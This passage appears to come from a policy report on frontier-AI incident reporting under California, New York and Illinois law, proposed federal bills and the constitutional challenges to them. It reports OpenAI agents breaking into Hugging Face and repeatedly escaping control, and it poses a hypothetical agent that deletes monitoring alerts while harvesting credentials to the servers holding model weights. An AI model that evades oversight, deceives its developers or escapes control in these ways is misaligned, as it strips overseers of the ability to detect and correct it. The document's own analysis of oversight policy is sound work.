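Much of what people understand about the summer's incidents came from outside government. Arnold and Llerena call outside experts "invaluable" in analyzing the break-in at Hugging Face. They describe academics, policy specialists, skeptics, and employees of OpenAI and its competitors working through the published facts in posts and blogs. METR and Redwood Research then added details that OpenAI had not published, such as the message board that about 1,200 agents had found.

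If OpenAI had reported only to Cal OES, almost none of these people could have helped. An agency with two posts can't replace several hundred knowledgeable people who are willing to argue about the subject for free. SB 53 doesn't stop a developer from also publishing its own account, but a company that has filed a confidential report may find it easier to tell the public that the state is handling the matter.

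Openness would also have left gaps, because outsiders could discuss only what OpenAI published or allowed METR and Redwood to investigate. A state office with the power to demand records could have examined more.

A sensible compromise would be to let a few vetted outsiders read the confidential reports. Illinois already allows something similar for its auditors, and federal statistical agencies let approved researchers study confidential business data in secure facilities. A state could do the same for the internal-use summaries and bar anyone who works for a competitor, although that would exclude some of the most knowledgeable people.

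Legislators could also limit how long incident reports stay secret. Two years after a developer fixes a weakness, a description of it is of little use to a thief, but researchers could still learn from it how the model found the weakness.

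## Whether the reports should go to the states or to Washington

Many people who oppose reporting to the states would accept mandatory reporting to a federal office. Many supporters of the state laws would also prefer a good federal law, but Congress hasn't passed one. So the two sides disagree mainly about what should happen until it does, and about how much of the state laws a federal law should replace.

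### The case for Washington

A developer offers the same model in all 50 states, so it would be simpler to describe it once, to one office. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, gives this reason for the federal bill he introduced in July 2026. His office's announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, presents a uniform standard as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

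A stronger argument for Washington is that federal experts are better able to understand the reports. Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief, argues in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) that states shouldn't have to manage major national security risks or conduct highly technical reviews. Federal experts have more resources and can use classified systems. Suppose a developer reports that its model has found a new way to attack power stations. A federal analyst with a security clearance might know that a foreign government is already trying something similar, but an official at Cal OES probably wouldn't.

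Federal officials can also check some of what developers report. By June 2026 CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for AI standards, had agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release, according to CSIS. No state office has such access. The federal government can also act abroad. On June 12 it used export controls to bar non-US citizens from two of Anthropic's models.

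The Trump administration also makes an argument about jurisdiction, calling AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, as quoted in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. But the administration has mostly asked for a light national standard, and its wish to stop the states doesn't mean it wants developers to send detailed reports to Washington.

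Some Democrats have also objected to California's legislation. In August 2024 Representatives Ro Khanna, Zoe Lofgren and six other Californians in Congress wrote to Governor Newsom asking him to veto SB 1047. They complained that the bill relied on guidance that the federal standards agency had not yet written. Scott Peters, who also signed the letter, now cosponsors Obernolte's bill. SB 1047 was much more demanding than SB 53, so the letter doesn't show that its signers would oppose today's state reports.

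Federal expertise is a good reason for federal officials to read the reports, but a weaker reason to keep them from the states, because a state can forward a copy. California and Illinois don't clearly allow their offices to forward the internal-use summaries, which federal analysts would probably most want to see. Legislators could fix that by adding one sentence to each state's law.

### The case for the states

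No federal statute requires a frontier developer to send the government a safety framework, risk summary or incident report of the kind the states require. CAISI's testing agreements and the testing program that President Trump set up by executive order in June 2026 are both voluntary, so a company that objects to the questions can stop taking part.

States have also acted while Congress argued. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Newsom signed SB 53 less than three months later. If the moratorium had survived in its original form, the country would probably have had no mandatory reports on frontier models in 2026.

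The states can try different rules, and Congress can copy the ones that work. CSIS observes that the strictest proposals have failed and the moderate ones have become law. No later state bill in its comparison kept SB 1047's shutdown requirement. Illinois kept the outside audits that California and New York dropped, so after 2028 Congress will be able to see whether the Illinois auditors find anything the companies missed or left out.

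This is an advantage only if someone studies the results. The three laws are also so alike that they test few alternatives. For example, they define an incident in almost the same way, so comparing their results will show little about whether a different definition would be better.

Brad Carson, the president of ARI, fears that a federal law would end state experimentation. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), he objects that an early version of the federal bill would turn the current minimum for state legislation into a maximum, so no state could fill the gap if Congress failed to update its law.

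### "Reverse federalism"

OpenAI has tried to combine the two positions. In June 2026 it published a blueprint for a federal law based on what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws first and Congress later turns the common text into a national rule. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes this approach as codifying recent and pending state laws.

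Lehane wrote in July that states can create a de facto national standard this way, step by step, even if Congress does nothing. He would limit state requirements to a safety framework with published risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. He warned that requiring anything more risks "policy creep" and a patchwork of rules that takes staff away from safety work.

The idea has worked well so far, since the federal bills borrow heavily from the three state laws. But it depends on every state legislature restraining itself, and OpenAI itself soon departed from the plan. In August, a month after Lehane's warning, the company asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training. If the legislature had agreed, California's law would have differed from the other two.

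California's AB 1 is the bigger test of the pattern, with its lower computing threshold and shorter incident deadline. Michigan's H.B. 4668 could also break it. According to CSIS, the bill would cover companies based on how much they spend on computing and let each developer decide whether and how to report incidents. A developer might then be covered in one state and exempt in another, which is a more serious difference than a change of deadline.

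### One incident, three states

Suppose that on Monday, March 1, 2027, an engineer at a large frontier developer notices that some alerts from the company's monitoring system are missing. At noon on Wednesday, the company finds from its logs that an AI agent working inside the company deleted the alerts while collecting passwords to the servers that hold the model's weights. Nobody is hurt or in imminent danger. The company accepts that the deception has materially increased catastrophic risk, so this is a critical safety incident in all three states.

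| Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|
| DIGIT, New York | Noon on Saturday, March 6 |
| Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Noon on Saturday, March 6 |
| Illinois attorney general | Noon on Saturday, March 6 |
| Cal OES, California | Thursday, March 18 |

All four offices ask for the same few facts, so the developer can write one page and send it to all of them by the earliest deadline. The extra work is perhaps a few hours of a lawyer's time. A single federal report would eliminate three submissions, but the developer would still have to do the investigation, which takes most of the effort.

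Routine filings multiply in the same way. In a year without incidents, the company sends 12 internal-use summaries, four to each state, when four in total might be enough. It also registers in New York and Illinois and, from 2028, pays for the Illinois audit. Of these requirements, only the audit adds a lot of work, and a federal law that also required audits wouldn't remove that work.

Companies may find it harder to keep track of the rules than to fill in the forms. CSIS gives Illinois's deadline for reporting an ordinary incident as 15 days, but the act sets it at 72 hours, as the Future of Privacy Forum reports. A company that relied on the CSIS figure could miss the deadline by more than a week.

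A larger problem could arise if the states interpreted the same words differently. Cal OES decided that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the definition of an incident. DIGIT could decide that a similar event in 2027 does. The developer would then have to report to New York but not to California, under nearly identical statutes. The practical course would be to report to every state, so the strictest interpretation would in effect become the rule. That would be a small burden if the report were one page, but a larger one if each office asked its own follow-up questions.

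### When a federal filing counts

Each state law already lets a suitable federal rule stand in for some or all of its own requirements. California's clause covers federal guidance documents as well as laws and regulations, according to CounselStack's copy of the statute. Once Cal OES has designated one, a developer can satisfy California's incident-reporting duty by telling the office that it intends to meet the federal standard and then meeting it, even if the federal standard doesn't require any reports to the state. A developer that chooses this option and then breaks the federal standard also violates California law.

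New York would still want its own copies, and Illinois would insist on federal audits. None of these clauses takes effect until a suitable federal rule exists. One candidate is the AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in June 2026. It would give companies seven days to tell the Commerce Department about certain dangerous incidents, including a model's attempts to evade human oversight, according to PYMNTS. In the most serious cases, the department would have to inform Congress within 48 hours. The seven-day deadline is shorter than California's 15 days but longer than the 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Cal OES could fairly easily accept such a law as a substitute if its list of incidents was broad enough, but DIGIT would have more reason to refuse.

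An equivalence clause has a clear advantage over preemption because the state keeps its own reporting requirement as a fallback. If Congress repealed the federal rule or an agency stopped enforcing it, Cal OES could withdraw its designation, and developers would have to resume reporting to California.

### What happened with cyber incidents

Congress has tried to simplify incident reporting before. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) required the federal cybersecurity agency to write one rule for companies in sectors such as energy, water and finance. The companies would have to report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24.

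The act also created a council to look for duplication. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security reported that the council had found 45 federal reporting requirements in force, run by 22 agencies. So the federal government alone had created a much worse patchwork than the one AI developers face.

When the cybersecurity agency proposed its rule in April 2024, it estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over 11 years, of which industry would pay about $1.4 billion. The rule would cover roughly 316,000 organizations, so each would pay an average of about $400 a year. Most would never have an incident to report. Congress had required a final rule by October 2025, but the agency missed that date and moved its target to May 2026.

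CIRCIA left the other 45 requirements in place. A company can skip the new report only if it already sends substantially similar information to another federal agency, on a similar timetable, and the two agencies have an agreement to share it. Without those agreements, the rule adds a 46th requirement, although it was meant to simplify reporting.

AI should be easier, because it involves three statutes with largely shared wording and perhaps a dozen companies. But CIRCIA shows the risk of ending state reports on the day Congress passes a law, since the federal reports might not begin for years.

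### Four federal proposals

The first federal move came in December 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to restrict some federal funds for states whose laws the administration considered onerous. Whether such lawsuits can succeed is a constitutional question. The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. It didn't create a reporting requirement itself or specify what companies would report, and it is doubtful that Congress has given a telecommunications regulator power over AI models. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so SB 53 took effect on schedule three weeks later.

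In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a short legislative framework, asking it to set a "minimally burdensome" national standard and preempt state laws on AI development. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, their zoning powers, and control over their own use of AI. These were recommendations, so they imposed no duties on developers and didn't change state law.

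Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4. Developers would have to report incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were at risk. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. For three years, states could not enforce laws that specifically regulate AI model development. According to Roll Call, Trahan's office said the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general helping to enforce the new standards. The draft would also preempt California's separate law on training data.

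The line between developing a model and deploying it is hard to draw. A transparency report, for example, describes how a developer tested its model, but the developer has to publish it when it releases the model. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt at a federal framework so far, but opposed passing it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. Industry, civil society and labor groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

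The same two sponsors introduced a narrower bill in July, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill drops the three-year ban on state laws about development and would instead bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas the federal law covers, which are transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists all three existing state laws as examples of what the clause is aimed at, despite the word "new."

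| | State laws | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports go to | State offices | CAISI | Under Secretary of Commerce; state attorneys general who opt in |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Loss of control that hurts nobody | Not covered by itself | Covered | Covered |
| Theft of weights that hurts nobody | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
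| Model deceives its developer and raises catastrophic risk | Covered | Not covered by itself | Covered |
| Reports on risk from internal use | Every three months by default | Yes | Every three months by default |
| Effect on state frontier laws | | Displaced for three years | Displaced, apparently with no end date |

### Would Washington learn more?

A federal office would learn much more about incidents under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) than the states do now. The act removes the requirement that someone be injured before a theft of model weights or a loss of control counts as a reportable incident. Under it, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the Hugging Face break-in and many of the 80 or more other times it reportedly lost control of its agents.

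The Under Secretary would also receive unredacted copies of the documents that companies publish with redactions. No state office routinely gets these copies. The bill requires an annual audit like Illinois's, and the biggest developers would have to hire a federally licensed organization to judge whether their precautions are adequate, with a report at least every six months. A large developer would therefore file fewer copies but might well do more work than under the state laws.

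States would also keep some access. An attorney general who opted in would receive incident reports and internal-use summaries, and could sue for penalties. California's attorney general would therefore get routine access to the summaries, which SB 53 doesn't clearly give him. Cal OES and DIGIT would have to rely on their states' attorneys general to pass anything on.

The bill is weaker in other places. Its ban on false statements covers only transparency reports and applies only if the developer knew the statement was inaccurate. SB 53's ban covers misleading statements about catastrophic risk more generally. Deliberately lying to a federal agency is already a crime, and that law would cover the confidential reports, but a misleading public framework might violate neither that law nor the bill's ban.

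Coverage would also change, because a developer would count as large only with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. That would include well-funded startups that the state laws mostly exempt, but not a company with $600 million in annual revenue that spends modestly on AI. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds by rule, but only Congress could lower them, even if dangerous models became cheaper to train.

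Preemption might also block California's next steps. AB 1's resident evaluators look like the kind of third-party verification that the FRONTIER Act would reserve for Washington. It is less clear whether the Act would preempt SB 27's limits on computing power, since a cap on research is neither an audit nor a report. SB 27's monthly disclosures would be at greater risk of preemption.

The switch to federal reporting could also leave a gap. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the reporting system, and companies would have at least a year to publish their frameworks and register. If the state duties ended on the day the president signed the bill, a developer could lose control of a model the next day and not have to report the incident to anyone. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement begins.

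### Where the bills stand

None of this is law. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on July 23, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action as of September. Moran's bill had only been referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026).

In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a stronger bill. It would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing Reuters). The senators had not published a text and still disagreed over who should run the safety tests.

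Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse. Democrats are set to control both chambers of the next Congress. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the midterms could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws. Obernolte would be in the minority, though Trahan could reintroduce the FRONTIER Act. New York's and Illinois's reporting duties will begin on January 1, two days before the new Congress.

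### What would settle it

A federal law would answer most of the argument for reporting to the states if it produced at least as much information as the state laws do. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call something similar, that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The FRONTIER Act meets the information test on incidents and audits, and it could meet it on the rest if Congress widened the act's ban on false statements and closed the gap in timing. It would also need a federal office that reads the reports, and nobody can judge whether the office will do so until it exists. A bill that preempted the state laws and provided only for voluntary testing would not meet the test.

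The other way to settle the dispute is to show that differing state rules cause real expense or delay. A developer might hold back a model because two states demanded incompatible reports, or it might publish its hours and show that reporting to the second and third states took nearly as long as reporting to the first. If state offices reached opposite conclusions about the same incident, that would also be evidence.

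Such evidence can hardly exist yet, because only California's frontier law was in force during 2026 and no developer has had to report under all three. The first quarterly summaries and incident reports of 2027 will show whether companies can send the same document to every state. If they can, the patchwork is mainly something that bills like AB 1 might create, and Congress has time to write a careful law. If the state offices start demanding different tests or formats, the case for a single federal report will be much stronger, even for people who want the reports to contain more.

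## Whether the constitution allows states to compel these reports

A company that objects to a state's reporting law can ask a federal court to block it, whatever Congress does. The company would probably argue that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, also protects its right to stay silent, and that the Constitution limits how far one state may burden trade with the rest of the country. The speech argument is the greater threat to reporting requirements, because a federal appeals court has already ruled against parts of two California laws on that ground.

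### When a state can make a company speak

States often require businesses to disclose information, and courts allow most of these requirements. How closely a court examines a disclosure law depends on what the law requires the company to say.

The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. If a lawyer advertised that clients would pay no fee unless they won, Ohio required the ad to add that losing clients might still owe court costs. The Court upheld the rule because it required only "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the terms of a service. Under this test, courts uphold a law if it is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and isn't unduly burdensome, so the state usually wins.

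Courts apply strict scrutiny, a much harsher test that few laws survive, when a law makes someone express an opinion on a controversial subject. The state must then show that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive rule would serve that interest.

Courts apply an intermediate test, from the case *Central Hudson*, to other commercial speech. The state must have a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance that interest without being more extensive than necessary.

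The first two tests leave a lot of room to argue about what counts as commercial speech. The basic definition is speech that proposes a sale. In close cases, judges also ask whether the statement is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product, and whether the speaker has an economic motive for making it. A confidential risk summary about a model that nobody can buy doesn't fit this description well.

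### Social media policies and harm to children

The two closest rulings come from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind federal trial courts in California. The same three judges heard both cases on the same day in July 2024, and Judge Milan Smith wrote both opinions.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024) concerned AB 587, which applied to social media companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue. Twice a year, each company had to send California's attorney general a report on its terms of service. The company had to disclose whether those terms defined hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and include any definitions. It also had to describe its policies on each category and report how many posts it had flagged and acted on. A company that left out or misrepresented required information risked a penalty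 of up to $15,000 per violation per day.

The court held that the parts about these categories probably violated the First Amendment. A company's definition of hate speech is a view on a politically fraught question, and the law made companies restate their views in the state's vocabulary. California replied that the law was only a transparency measure, to which Judge Smith responded, "transparency into what?" California also argued that a company without such a policy could say so, but he found that this didn't change the nature of the speech. He applied strict scrutiny, and California didn't argue that the law could survive it.

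*NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024) concerned California's Age-Appropriate Design Code. Before offering a new online service that children were likely to use, a business had to write a report on whether the service could harm them, for instance by exposing them to "harmful, or potentially harmful, content". It then had to make a timed plan to reduce the risks it identified, and had to give the attorney general the report on request.

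The court again found a probable violation. A business can't estimate the risk that children will see harmful material without deciding what material is harmful, so the law compelled an opinion. Requiring a plan to reduce that risk made the constitutional problem worse because it turned companies into censors for the state. The court thought California could have protected children in less restrictive ways, such as encouraging companies to offer content filters and teaching parents to use them.

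Both rulings were preliminary. The court decided that the challengers were likely to win, which a company has to show to get a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks a law while the case continues. The court also left much of each law undecided. In *X Corp.*, it expressly didn't rule on the requirements to disclose the text of the terms of service and describe how the company enforced them. Those requirements mentioned no controversial category.

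Goldman (2024), a law professor who filed a brief in *NetChoice*, wrote in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code* that the decision cast doubt on other laws that make businesses assess risks, including laws on AI. The opinion itself is narrower. The court wrote that a duty to measure certain risks and disclose them to the government "might not create a problem", and objected to this one because the risk in question was children's exposure to disfavored speech. That passage is probably the strongest support in either opinion for defenders of SB 53.

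### Facts, test results and opinions

Suppose a developer writes three sentences to Cal OES. They are invented, but each is typical of something the frontier laws ask for.

| Sentence | What it conveys | Exposure to a First Amendment challenge |
|---|---|---|
| "On May 3 the model changed the chemical dosing and falsified its logs." | An event and its date | Low |
| "In testing, the model broke into 40 of 100 practice networks." | A measurement | Low to moderate |
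| "We believe the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack is acceptably small." | A judgment | High |

The first sentence is close to what employers already have to tell safety agencies when a worker dies. A company might find it embarrassing, but whether the dosing changed is a matter of fact. The part of the state's form where the company must say why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident is slightly riskier constitutionally. For an incident of deception, the company has to explain that the model's behavior materially increased catastrophic risk, and honest engineers could disagree about that. A legislature worried about a legal challenge could require only the facts and let officials classify the incident.

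Test results are also mostly factual. In *NetChoice* the court contrasted the children's law with a California privacy rule that makes large businesses disclose how many requests they receive to delete or correct personal data, which it described as "purely factual information". A success rate on a hacking test is similar, though someone had to choose the test. A company could complain that the number alone makes its model look more dangerous than it is, but the laws let it add an explanation, which weakens that complaint.

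The company's judgment of catastrophic risk is the most exposed. Some developers think these dangers are serious and others think they are exaggerated, so a challenger could argue that the state is forcing companies to take part in a public controversy. It could add that "catastrophic risk" is the state's phrase, with a statutory definition the company might never have chosen. That would closely follow the reasoning in *X Corp.*

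The part of the definition about help with making weapons looks especially open to challenge, because a model gives that help in words. A company could claim that the state is making it assess the danger of speech, as in *NetChoice*. But instructions for releasing a pathogen are very different from posts about eating disorders, and the frontier laws already exclude information that is easily available elsewhere. The other parts of the definition concern what a model does rather than what it says.

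California could also argue that SB 53 compels less opinion than either of the earlier laws. It doesn't require developers to call a model dangerous, and the internal-use summary covers only assessments the company has made. *X Corp.* weakens this argument, because the social media law also required companies to report only policies they already had.

This is a problem for people who want stronger reports. AB 1's compulsory risk assessments would make a company form an opinion, disclose it, and act on it by addressing severe threats. Requiring companies to form an opinion and act on it would make AB 1 more like the children's law. A requirement to run specified tests and report the scores would be easier to defend in court than a requirement to judge whether a model is safe, but the tests would go out of date.

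If a court did apply strict scrutiny, the state's interest in preventing an attack that kills more than 50 people would be about as compelling as any a government can have. The state would have a harder time showing that a narrower law wouldn't work. A company might point to its testing agreement with CAISI, and California could reply that the agreement is voluntary.

Even if a court struck down the requirement to report risk judgments, the other reporting requirements might survive. In both 2024 cases, the Ninth Circuit blocked particular provisions and sent questions about the rest back to the trial court. Its decisions don't bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, which could read the same words differently. Appeals courts covering Texas and Florida had applied the lenient test to social media disclosure rules, although Judge Smith noted that those rules hadn't required disclosures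 about controversial categories.

### Does confidentiality help?

California made this argument in *NetChoice*, pointing out that the reports on harm to children would stay confidential even after the attorney general received them. The court replied that the First Amendment can still apply when only the government will read what a company writes. It cited a 2021 Supreme Court decision against a California rule that made charities disclose their major donors to the attorney general.

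Judge Smith accepted that confidentiality reduces the burden of having to speak on a controversial subject, which helps the state when a court considers whether a law is narrow enough. He added that it may also make the law less effective at informing the public.

SB 53's transparency reports describe products on sale, so California can call them information for customers and ask courts to apply one of the easier tests. The internal-use summaries don't go to customers, and they contain the kind of judgment most open to challenge, so they are the most likely of the reports to face strict scrutiny. But they are meant to inform officials, so it matters less that the public can't read them, and the state could more easily show that it had kept the burden small. If the summaries reached only a few officials, a company would also find it harder to claim that the state was shaming it into changing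 its views.

### xAI and the training-data law

A case about a different California law, AB 2013, could settle much of this question. The law requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train their systems. It lists 12 topics for the summary, including the sources of the data, its approximate size, when the developer collected it and whether it contains personal information.

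xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the first deadline. It argues that California is compelling it to speak, that publishing the summary would destroy the value of its trade secrets and so amount to taking its property without compensation, and that the law is too vague to follow.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on March 4, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models; a doctor, for example, might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. He was inclined to think the disclosures were factual and uncontroversial, but he used the intermediate test because the Supreme Court has rarely applied *Zauderer* outside cases about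 misleading advertising.

His ruling was a narrow win for California. He found that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of eventually winning but hadn't shown it was likely to. Evidence might later show that the summaries are of little use to consumers, or that the state had asked for more than it needed. On vagueness, he thought the list of topics made it clear enough what a "high-level summary" had to contain.

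xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The court had published no decision by November 28. Developers still have to post their summaries in the meantime, and Judge Bernal has paused the case in his own court until the appeal is over.

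The appeal is only about whether to block the law temporarily, but the judges will probably have to decide which level of scrutiny applies, and that decision could affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reported in July that strict scrutiny would put nearly any disclosure law at risk. That seems right for the frontier laws in particular. A dataset's size and source are more obviously facts than a forecast of catastrophe is, so if California has to meet strict scrutiny to make developers disclose their datasets' size and source, it will struggle to make them disclose such forecasts.

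A win for California would settle less. If the judges uphold AB 2013 because it gives consumers facts about a product, requirements to report incidents and test results would look more likely to survive, but a company could still argue that being made to share its opinions about risk is different. Under the intermediate test, SB 53 might have a stronger justification than AB 2013, since preventing deaths is a weightier reason than helping shoppers.

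Some free-speech advocates support the state. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University filed a brief arguing that transparency laws let people make informed decisions "as both consumers and citizens" (Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026)). Another brief, from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had almost 30 co-signatories. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at that group, told Transformer he expected the courts to lean toward California. He also worried that repeated requests for injunctions could make AI laws stop and start unpredictably, even if the companies eventually lose.

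### A suspended law in Colorado

A lawsuit stopped enforcement of Colorado's 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, before any judge had ruled on the constitutional questions. The law required developers and users of AI to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions such as hiring, lending and college admissions, and to disclose and report certain information. xAI sued on April 9, 2026. The company claimed that the law compelled speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague, and denied companies equal protection, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

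The Justice Department asked to join the case on April 24, its first intervention in a challenge to a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump had told the department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge such laws, so many people read the move as the start of a campaign against the states.

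But the Justice Department (2026) alleged that Colorado violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, rather than adopting xAI's argument about compelled speech. It objected that the law made companies prevent unintended differences in how their products affect people of different races or sexes, while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. That theory would hardly help against SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, because their definitions of catastrophic risk don't involve race or sex. The task force would need another theory to challenge the frontier laws, most likely one about interstate commerce.

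Three days later a magistrate judge granted a joint request from xAI, the department and Colorado's attorney general to suspend enforcement. The order protects companies from penalties for anything they do until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Colorado then repealed the law on May 14 and replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect in January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026).

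*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the suit was still pending on October 8 and enforcement was still suspended. The attorney general had scheduled a hearing later that month on rules for the new law. The case therefore sets no precedent for or against compelled reports, but it does show that a company can get months of relief if a state is already reconsidering its law. California, New York and Illinois have shown no sign of reconsidering theirs.

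### Pigs, models and interstate trade

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred from this that states can't obstruct that commerce even when Congress hasn't acted, a principle called the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts will probably strike down a state law that favors local businesses over outsiders. They can also strike down a law that treats both alike if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

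Perault and Ramaswamy, writing for Andreessen Horowitz in 2025, relied on the second rule. They argued that a state law about how companies develop models affects the whole country, because developers build one model for everyone. They said people in other states bear most of the costs, while the benefits to the state that passed the law may be small or speculative.

The main obstacle to this argument is the pork case that Frazier discussed, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2023. California's ban applied wherever the farm was, and Californians buy nearly all their pork from other states, so farmers elsewhere would pay for most of the changes. The producers said compliance would raise farm costs by about 9%. They argued that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states. The Court rejected that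 rule, noting that many state laws affect people elsewhere and that California was treating its own farmers no better than anyone else's.

The justices were more divided over weighing a law's burdens against its benefits. Three thought judges had no sensible way to compare farmers' costs with Californians' moral objections to cruelty. Four would have let the producers try to prove that the burden was too great. The producers lost, but a majority of the Court preserved the balancing test, so a company with good evidence can still make Andreessen Horowitz's argument.

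That evidence would be hard to find for these reports. SB 53 applies equally to developers inside and outside California, and several of the largest are based there, so it is hard to portray the law as a way to burden out-of-state companies. The paperwork probably costs large developers less than 1% of revenue, and they can comply without changing their models. A company that sues has to prove that the burden is excessive, so the shortage of cost data that Perault and Ramaswamy conceded in 2026 would weaken its case.

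The objection would be stronger against laws that control development. If Cal OES used its AB 1 powers to stop a training run in a Texas data center, the halt could cost hundreds of millions of dollars and delay a product for customers in every state. SB 27's limits on computing power would raise the same issue. California could still rely on *Ross*, but a court would have a real burden to weigh.

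Companies have so far treated this argument as a backup. X Corp. included it in its suit over social media reports but didn't rely on it when asking for an injunction. NetChoice also raised it against the children's law, but the trial court blocked that law on other grounds without ruling on it. xAI used it in Colorado but not among its three main arguments against AB 2013. Congress could remove the objection by expressly allowing states to require the reports. It could also end the reports by preempting the state requirements.

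### Suits against the frontier laws themselves

Transformer's July article on the legal threats to SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 mentioned no suit against any of them. It described the danger to them as coming from a broad ruling in the AB 2013 case. This is some evidence that nobody had challenged the three laws in court by then, but it doesn't rule out a less prominent suit or a later one.

Companies also have practical reasons not to sue. OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly supported laws of this kind, so a suit from either would be awkward. A developer that already publishes a safety framework would struggle to convince a judge that having to publish one causes it much harm. xAI is the obvious candidate to sue, given its record, but it might prefer to wait for the Ninth Circuit to choose a legal test. New York and Illinois could face their first challenges soon after their laws take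 effect on January 1.
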